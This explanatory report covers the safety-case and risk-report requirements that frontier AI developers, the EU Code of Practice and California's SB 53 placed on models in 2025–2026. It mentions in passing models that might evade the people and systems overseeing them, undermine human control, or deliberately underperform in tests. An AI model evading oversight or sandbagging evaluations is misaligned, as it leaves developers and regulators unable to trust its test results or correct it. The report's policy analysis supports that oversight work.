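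Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the misuse example, is more positive. He believes that thinking about safety cases has improved his understanding of AI risk, and that the leading developers could already make a strong case that their systems are safe from some kinds of misuse. But he does not expect a strong safety case for vastly superhuman systems for at least five years. In the near term, he would rather have policymakers require companies to report the risks they find, because full safety cases take more work and are harder to win political support for. Others in the field still think developers should have to justify releasing systems that might be dangerous.

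Much of the disagreement is about what a company would do if it could not make a convincing safety case. Requiring a case could prevent a disaster if the company would then hold the model back. If it would release the model anyway, outsiders would learn more from a frank account of the dangers than from a weak argument that the model is safe.

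## How developers rewrote their frameworks, 2025 to mid-2026

At the end of 2024, Anthropic's framework required an affirmative case for each notably more capable model, while Google DeepMind's listed a safety case as one option. Over the next eighteen months, Google DeepMind made an approved safety case a condition of releasing its most dangerous models. Anthropic dropped its requirement, along with its pledge to pause, and promised regular public reports on risk instead. OpenAI revised its framework and then added a second one for regulators.

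### Google DeepMind's safety case reviews

In February 2025, Google DeepMind decided that all critical capabilities warranted a safety case. A corporate governance body would review each case, with "general availability deployment occurring only if it is approved". This tightened the 2024 framework, under which the company could have chosen weaker safeguards and never written a case.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework replaced "general availability" with "external deployments", which, read literally, includes limited releases. It also extended the rule to "large scale internal deployments" of models that can automate AI research or substantially accelerate it. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that such models might act in ways nobody directed, and that companies would probably build them into their own development work. For both kinds of deployment, the governance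 function had to find "the safety case regarding each CCL the model has reached to be adequate" (a CCL is a Critical Capability Level). The company could still continue developing a model without a safety case.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind put a new document at the centre of the process: the residual risk assessment, an evaluation of the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. The company also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for models that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. A model at one of these levels needs only the assessment, but at the higher Critical Capability Levels the assessment must be "supplemented with a safety case".

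The April version also reworded the approval rule. The governance function now "determines the residual risk to be acceptable", taking the safety case into account. If reviewers thought a case was badly argued but the risk was probably low, the September wording would have required them to send the case back, whereas the April wording arguably lets them approve the release. This may make little difference in practice, since the same people will presumably read the same documents.

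Other changes in April made the framework stricter. Internal deployments now need review if they are "high-risk", for example if staff use the model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research, even on a small scale. Google DeepMind also removed the words "for example" from its conditions for accepting risk, so they no longer read as illustrations. It now requires periodic assessments of any model with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. In September, the company had described its approach to such models as only illustrative.

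Google DeepMind can take other companies' models into account when it judges misuse risk. It reasons that if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. This is true of the added risk, but it makes a safety case easier to write as competitors get more careless. If several developers reason this way, each can correctly conclude that it adds little risk even though the total risk is large.

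As in 2024, the company does not require a safety case to show that a model is still below every threshold. If its assessment finds that the model has not reached any of them, the framework treats the risk as acceptable.

Google DeepMind does not say in its framework who sits on "the appropriate governance function". Google (2026) names the company's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. Outside experts help analyse risk "as needed". One critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the April update overall but calls its governance section "thin" and objects that the company still relies on internal judgement. The criticism is fair, because the section is a single paragraph that names no committee.

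### OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework and its framework for regulators

OpenAI issued a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under it, staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on how the company has dealt with the danger. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The arrangement resembles Anthropic's pair of reports from 2024.

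OpenAI also replaced its four risk ratings with two capability thresholds, which METR quotes in its comparison of frameworks. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion.

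What that sentence requires depends mostly on the word "sufficiently". The thresholds describe quite concretely what a model must be able to do before the rule applies, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets its legal duties. The document serves as OpenAI's published framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as the public summary of the framework the company keeps under the EU Code of Practice. It accompanies the Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation", according to OpenAI (2026), and covers internal practices that go beyond the law.

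OpenAI's new framework defines severe harm to include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It restores manipulation as a risk category, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It sets three capability tiers for the other categories but none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks companies can best address by monitoring models after release.

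The framework also includes OpenAI's closest equivalent to a safety case requirement. The company documents "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. These conditions are much like the "defeaters" in the UK institute's cyber template. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards.

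OpenAI treats the results of a one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting and software may bring out more. It reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule this out. A safety case would likewise put the burden of proof on the developer, who would have to show that the model is safe.

OpenAI's rules on review are looser. The company "may" ask outside experts for help, and their recommendations inform the justification "as available and appropriate". The board of its Irish subsidiary provides oversight for EU purposes. The framework covers internal use only "in some cases", when the risk is that a model will evade the people and systems overseeing it. OpenAI did not address training runs with safety cases until later in 2026.

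### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made only modest changes to its policy in 2025. In March it split its threshold for AI research into two, and the lower one was the automation of entry-level research. If a model crossed that lower threshold, Anthropic would need to make an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

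On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, keeping a promise it had made when it released the previous model.

Two weeks later, the company released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed both the threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case. Williams and Freund highlighted the change in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic now recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

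The new policy also dropped the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had presented the old policy as a public promise to hold back any potentially catastrophic model until safeguards made the risk acceptable. Anthropic now promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. If it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make similarly strong arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

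Outside those situations, Anthropic can still choose to pause. An April 2026 amendment made this explicit, and the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer.

Under the July 2026 text, a model is "highly capable" if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI contributions plausibly double the pace of AI progress. To illustrate the second condition, Anthropic supposes that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

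The July amendment clarified that this condition concerns the overall pace of progress. It would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend would not be evidence of that. However, this means models might do much of the research without triggering the strictest parts of the policy.

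### The company's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. One was that nobody could tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A lengthy laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had taken precautions anyway, but it thought the evidence was too weak to persuade governments and other developers to do the same.

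Another reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had made little progress at the US federal level. Finally, some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

These changes reflected a worry that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

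Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing regardless of what its competitors did, and that the company was responsible for that impression. The earlier policy had in fact allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones.

Williams and Freund accept that the competition problem is real, but think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. In their view, breaking the pledge would have embarrassed the company, and keeping it would have shown the world that a leading developer considered the danger serious. They argue that it will not have the same effect if the company admits in a report that the risk is too high but releases the model anyway. They also fear other companies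 will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return.

They nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably. They had never thought a pause very likely, and a company that must pause on crossing a threshold has a reason to deny crossing it, so keeping the pledge could have made Anthropic's reports less honest. But they argued that a company that blames weak regulation should lobby harder for strong regulation. They would also have liked more promises that were unconditional, such as a minimum budget for safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models.

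The competition argument explains why Anthropic might not want to pause alone. It is a much weaker reason for dropping the duty to write an affirmative case, because writing one would burden the company far less than a pause and would not require competitors to do anything. Anthropic would probably reply that its new reports cover much of the same material.

### Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps

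Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. For each kind of threat, Anthropic must give its evidence, describe its safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether it thinks the benefits to the world justify that risk.

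In the policy, Anthropic promises to disclose when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' systems. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that industry-wide risk is already high, it must also describe how its competitors compare and what it has done to warn the public.

Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and decide what to do about development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report only afterwards, but both must approve it if comparisons with competitors play a major role in the decision.

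Anthropic must commission an external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Its models did not meet this condition when the policy came out, although it was already running trial reviews. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an external review and has had to approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal ties to anyone who works there.

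The reviewers see an almost complete text of the report and comment on its reasoning, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings within 30 days. They may write what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information. They cannot stop a release, and they receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, when the executives have already approved it. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier, and calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations do this work.

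Employees provide another check. At first, the company was to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Since July 2026, it has had to show them to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions. The company says some details relevant to risk are too sensitive to share with a growing workforce.

The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals. The goals include finding jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, and keeping central records of all critical development work so that AI can search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken one merely because it has failed to reach it. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two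 of the goals, including one to launch ambitious security research projects.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developers

Other companies' rules mostly state when they will act on a danger. The table uses the threshold rules that METR quoted in December 2025 and METR's record of which frameworks include conditions for halting.

| Developer | What the threshold rule asks for | Reviewer named in that rule | Conditions for halting |
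|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A finding on whether Meta can mitigate a critical risk | None | Release and development |
| Microsoft | A rating from low to critical, which informs decisions on safeguards and deployment | None | Release and development |
| Amazon | "Appropriate safeguards" once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold | None; the development team applies the safeguards | Release |
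| xAI | Numerical thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | None | Release |
| Chinese developers | No published framework in METR's count | – | – |

None of these rules explicitly requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, though a company may still make one when it decides on a release. METR does not include such an argument among the nine common elements it looks for. It finds accountability measures in all four Western companies' frameworks, but it counts oversight by a company's own board as well as by third parties, so its tally is weak evidence that the oversight is independent.

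By then, twenty companies had made the Seoul commitments. METR counted twelve published frameworks, so by its count at least eight signatories had not published one. Zhipu.ai, the Chinese company among the original signatories, was not on METR's list.

### From safety case to report

Google DeepMind kept the term "safety case" but gave safety cases a supporting role, with little apparent loss. Anthropic changed both the name and the substance. On the first of the four tests, the claim of acceptable risk, a Risk Report is less strict than the affirmative case it replaced. Anthropic previously had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were adequate, but it can now report that the risk is high and the benefits outweigh it. Google DeepMind and OpenAI still have to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, though each sets its own definition of "acceptable".

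Anthropic now does better on the second test. It used to cover capabilities and safeguards in separate reports, but a Risk Report must connect the two, add evidence about how the model tends to behave, and cover some models that the public cannot use. OpenAI's "justification" also passes this test, because the company must document its reasons as well as its results.

Independent review remains the weakest point at all three companies. Anthropic's rules for it are the most detailed, but they require a review only when the Trust asks for one or when a heavily redacted report covers a kind of model that the company did not yet have in February 2026.

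The largest change is on the fourth test. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards or restrict the model if its argument failed. Its executives can still refuse a release, but a failed argument no longer obliges them to, except in the two situations involving competitors. They may also use a model internally before publishing an analysis of it, since the policy gives them 30 days to publish after they determine that the model poses significantly greater risks. Google DeepMind's written rule is now stricter, because it cannot release a model at a Critical Capability Level until the governance function approves, although everyone with the power to refuse works for Google.

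## The EU Code of Practice and its model reports, 2024 to 2026

In July 2025, a group of independent experts finished a voluntary European Union code under which a developer explains why the risks of each of its most capable models are acceptable. The developer sends this explanation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office does not have to approve it before the developer releases the model.

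### From the AI Act to the Code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* that the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

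Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission quoted in the first draft of the Code, requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

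A developer could do all this without arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code requires that argument, and following the Code is one way to show compliance with the Act. Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". The law firm Freshfields calls this a "comply or explain" mechanism in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024).

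*The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the AI Act as product safety legislation that relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are technical rules written by European standards bodies. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Code offers less protection, because following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

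Some of the people who wrote this chapter had earlier called for safety cases. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the three working groups responsible for it. Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, vice-chaired another.

### What changed between the drafts

The term "safety case" does not appear in the final chapter or in the provisions on developers' reports in the November and December 2024 drafts. But the drafters tried several elements of safety cases and kept some of them.

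The November draft required a "Safety and Security Report" for every systemic-risk model a company developed. The company had to base any decision to develop or deploy the model on this report, which had to be detailed enough for someone else to assess the methods. For more severe risks, outsiders would review the results. Before making the decision, the company would send the AI Office the same report it used internally. It also had to specify when its decisions would require outside input or "authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. This raised the possibility that a public authority would have to agree to a decision, but the company could presumably have answered "never", so it was not a licensing rule.

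The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in December, renamed the document the Model Report. Its requirements for the report were very close to the definition of a safety case. The company had to give "a clear chain of reasoning" from the evidence to the safety claims it used to justify deployment, and state when its conclusions would no longer hold.

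The drafters dropped the rule that a company must give the AI Office the same report it used internally. Some respondents had called the rule onerous, and the drafters worried that legal departments might start to require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. That would be a real drawback, but dropping the rule also has one, because a company may now write one argument for itself and another for the regulator.

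The December draft also contained numerical targets, such as having 75% of the evaluations in a Model Report show high validity. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed these targets in March and "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead. Removing the targets did little harm, because a company could have met most of them with a dangerous model.

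The experts had planned to finish by 1 May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July. It replaced the "clear chain of reasoning" with a "detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The new wording specifies less about the argument's structure and more about what it must establish, whereas under the December draft the company could choose which safety claims to defend.

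The final text gave outsiders a smaller role than the November draft had. A company now describes whether and how outside input influences its decisions, and the text no longer uses the word "authorisation". The company can deliver its report at release instead of before the decision. The December draft had said that companies should, where possible, define their risk levels on a common scale and follow any AI Office guidance on what counts as unacceptable. In the final text, each company sets and justifies its own criteria.

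### From identifying risks to deciding on release

A signatory begins with a safety framework, as most leading companies already did. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. It then assesses the model in several stages.

When identifying risks under the Code, a company must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

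To analyse the risks, the company tests the model, works out how each kind of harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate". The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

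Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is about as safe as an existing model, or the company searched early and found no one qualified, for instance after keeping a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This is sensible, but the company decides how much to allow.

**Acceptance.** The company compares its results with the risk tiers in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must still be below at least one of them. The company must also justify how using these tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues had asked for this in 2024.

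Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must first reduce the risks and repeat the assessment. They may have to restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it from the market.

On paper, the Code's final acceptance rules are stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which allows benefits to outweigh a high risk. The November draft of the Code allowed for a cost-benefit analysis, and the December draft encouraged companies to consider benefits, but the final rules do not mention benefits. A company might still try to include them in its own definition of "acceptable", and the AI Office would then have to decide whether that was a fair reading of the Code.

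### The reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2 of the Code covers the part of the Model Report that most resembles a safety case. The company must give a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision.

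A safety margin is the gap a company keeps between its test results and the point at which it would consider the risk unacceptable. It has to allow for errors in the tests, improvements to the model after release, and the chance that someone will bypass the safeguards.

Suppose, for example, that a developer decides a model without special safeguards is too dangerous to release if it can complete 50% of a set of difficult cyberattack tasks. Its testers get the new model to complete 30%. With earlier models, outsiders eventually did up to 5 percentage points better than the company's own testers, and new software tools added up to 10 points within six months. The developer therefore adds 15 points to the test result as a margin. This puts the model at 45%, which is below the limit. A model that scored 40% in testing would be at 55%, and the developer would need stronger safeguards before releasing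 it.

The developer would need to justify each of these numbers, explaining why 50% is the right limit, why these tasks are a good guide to real attacks, and why the next six months should resemble the past. The 50% limit is the hardest to defend, because a margin only helps if the limit is roughly right, and a model might help attackers in ways the tasks do not measure.

The developer would also list the conditions under which the argument fails, such as a new tool that raises the model's score by more than 20 points, or a real attack in which a similar model did something the tests had suggested it could not do. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report within a reasonable time.

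The rule is stricter for changes the company makes to the model itself. If a change would materially undermine the justification, the company must complete a new assessment and update the report before it releases the changed model. It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

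### How the parts compare

The justification that OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* comes almost directly from Measure 7.2. The table compares the rest of the Code with a safety case.

| Part of a safety case | Closest part of the Code | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Description of the model, its versions and its expected uses | Very little |
| Objective | Risk acceptance criteria and tiers | The company sets them, and they may concern capabilities rather than harm |
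| Argument | Detailed justification, with safety margins | No required structure |
| Evidence | Test results, risk estimates, safeguards and outside evaluators' reports | Very little |
| Conditions for failure | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold | Very little |
| Upkeep | Updates after material changes, and usually every six months | Very little |
| Independent review | Outside evaluators test the model | Nobody has to review the whole argument before release |
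| Decision | The company proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable | No regulator has to agree |

As evidence, the company must provide all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, describe how it obtained them, and compare the model's risks with and without safeguards. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and supply more if the AI Office asks. Random samples make it harder to show only the model's best behaviour, but if a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, five samples have about a 95% chance of missing it.

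### Are Model Reports safety cases?

A Model Report that follows these rules is in effect a safety case. It clearly passes the first of the four tests and passes the second fairly well. A company could satisfy the rule on justification with a few paragraphs that never connect the test results to the conclusion, but the AI Office could reasonably object that this was not "detailed".

The best argument against calling the model report a safety case is that the regulator does not have to accept it before the model is released. Offshore operators have to wait for acceptance, but an AI company need only give the AI Office its report "by the time" it releases the model. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver most of the report up to 15 business days later, but it must still send an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons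 for proceeding, but not the test results or the evaluators' reports. The AI Office may therefore have the company's argument without most of the evidence for up to three weeks while the public is already using the model.

This objection shows that a Model Report is not a *regulator-approved* safety case. But companies also write safety cases for their own decisions, and the Code requires them to finish their assessment before releasing the model.

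A different objection concerns models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, a model must not score higher than the earlier model on light-weight benchmarks, except for minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm, and know of no other difference that would make it riskier. The earlier model must either have been through the full process or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. A model that was already on the market may never have been assessed under the Code, but there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

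The comparison resembles the one in the first version of SB 1047 and has a similar weakness. If a company compares each model only with the one just before it, small increases in risk could accumulate into a large one. Ten increases of 2% compound to about 22%. A similarly safe model still needs a Model Report, which must justify the comparison. The company can skip only outside testing, routine six-monthly updates and publication.

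The Code falls furthest short of what Clymer and colleagues or the IDAIS signatories in Venice wanted when it comes to independent review, the third test. Under Samwald and colleagues' strict definition of independence, an evaluator may have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. But the evaluator's job is to test the model, and nobody outside the company has to check whether the results support the conclusion or to argue the opposite case. The AI Office can do this, since it gets the report with only the redactions that national security laws require, but the Code does not oblige it to.

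The public cannot easily fill the gap either. The November draft would have had companies publish their reports with sensitive parts removed. The final text requires only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it can omit the justification, which is the part that makes the report a safety case. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how to get round a safeguard, but these rarely apply to the whole argument.

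### Signatories and enforcement

*Second Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Released, Reflecting Stakeholder Feedback*, by the auditing company BABL AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Aleph Alpha among the developers committed to the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that requires Model Reports. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

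Meta's objection had some support in the text of the Act. Freshfields had already observed that the first draft of the Code introduced obligations that were not in the Act, and Article 55 does not mention acceptance criteria or a duty not to proceed. The counterargument is that a company cannot sensibly "mitigate" a risk without deciding how much of it may remain. This supports a duty to set some limit, but it is weaker support for the particular contents of a Model Report, and a company outside the Code could try to satisfy the Commission with a different kind of document.

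The Code may influence companies that have not signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and thought it might shape expectations elsewhere. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the chapter and includes a section on model reports.

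The duties in the Act applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers to request information, get access to models and recall them began only on 2 August 2026, according to the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The delay was meant to give companies time to work with the AI Office, but it also meant that a company could submit a weak justification during that year without much immediate risk.

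Information requests followed in late August 2026. A request can show the Commission how a company reached its conclusion, but it does not settle whether the conclusion was right. The power to recall a model matters more for the fourth test, because it lets a public authority reverse a release, even though the authority cannot prevent one by withholding approval. Recall is useful against harms that develop slowly, but it does little about a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot get the copies back.

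Outsiders cannot easily judge how good the reports are. Article 55 places the information that companies submit under the Act's confidentiality rules, and OpenAI's public document of May 2026 summarises its framework but not its argument about any particular model. Under the Code, AI Office staff are the only critics who can be sure of seeing the full argument.

### Models that stay inside the company

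The rules are weakest for models that a company uses but does not release. A company must write a Model Report before it places a model on the EU market. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

Some internal uses are still covered. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and then sells that system or puts it into service. There is an exception for some purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that used such a model to run its European customer support would therefore probably need a Model Report, but if its researchers used the model to help develop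 the next one, the company could say that this was research. The line between these uses is unclear, and using models to develop new ones is what most worries people who fear runaway AI progress.

The December 2024 draft addressed internal deployment more directly. It would have required a company to assess the risks and document the evidence in a Model Report before deploying a model "internally or externally". Under the final text, signatories must still run lighter tests throughout development, and may continue developing or using a model only if they find the risks acceptable. But they have to complete the full assessment only before release, or when something undermines an existing report. Google DeepMind's own framework now goes further by requiring an internal review before high-risk internal deployments.

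When a company releases a model, its Model Report must describe how the company has already used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. The report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, and whether it will use other AI systems to do so. The AI Office may therefore learn something about unreleased models from the reports on released ones. But a company that kept its most capable model for its own research and never put it on the market would not have to write a Model Report on it.

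## US state laws after the SB 1047 veto, 2025 to 2026

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked three experts to advise California on frontier AI. Their advice shaped a transparency law the state passed in 2025, and New York and Illinois soon passed similar laws. All three laws require developers to publish or report their safety practices but do not require official approval before release.

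### The California report

The experts were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's advice in June 2025 under the motto "trust but verify". It contains no argument for or against any bill.

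Bommasani and colleagues thought AI companies disclosed too little about where they get their training data, how they keep models safe and secure, how they test them before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. They recommended that governments start by making companies publish this information to clear standards, so that others could check it. They also recommended protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators legal protection when they test models, and collecting reports of harm after release, since even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious accident.

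Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. Bommasani and colleagues replied, in effect, that policymakers should not wait for observed harm. They considered the science of testing AI too immature to provide evidence like that from randomised trials in medicine, so they also counted modelling, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence. They wanted policies that would produce more evidence for later decisions, as a transparency law does.

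Under "trust but verify", the developer goes ahead and others examine what it has disclosed, whereas most safety case proposals, including that of Bengio and colleagues, wanted developers of powerful systems to demonstrate safety first. The closest match among those proposals is an arrangement Buhl and colleagues described as a possible interim step, in which companies give the government safety cases for information only. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung reviewed a draft of the California report, but this did not commit them to its conclusions.

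### The framework that SB 53 makes binding

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

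The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

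A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including:

- how it sets capability thresholds and tests whether a model has reached them;
- which safeguards it applies as a result;
- how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
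- how it protects unreleased model weights;
- how it manages the risks of internal use, such as a model getting round the people and systems that oversee it.

The company must then follow the framework it has written. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. This is the law's main advance on the Seoul commitments, which nobody could enforce. But SB 53 does not require companies to keep risk below a threshold, or to hold a model back if they can't, as they promised in Seoul.

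Legislators told companies which subjects to cover in their frameworks and left the content to them. A company that promises never to release a model above a certain threshold until a committee has approved a safety case commits a violation if it skips the committee, but a company that says it considers a range of factors before release has promised almost nothing it could break. The law therefore gives companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. Public criticism and the duty to explain how the framework incorporates national and international standards both encourage more specific promises, but less strongly than the threat of a fine discourages them.

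Firm promises can have considerable legal effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its SB 53 framework, includes a promise, taken from the EU Code, to justify a model's systemic risks. California's Attorney General could arguably enforce that promise too. If so, OpenAI has a legal duty in California to write something close to a safety case, although the legislature did not ask for safety cases.

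A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this allows a company to loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and tell the public a few weeks later.

### Reports at release and on internal use

Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller companies must provide mainly basic product information, including the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all this in a system card, as the leading developers already did.

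A developer may redact trade secrets and any information whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

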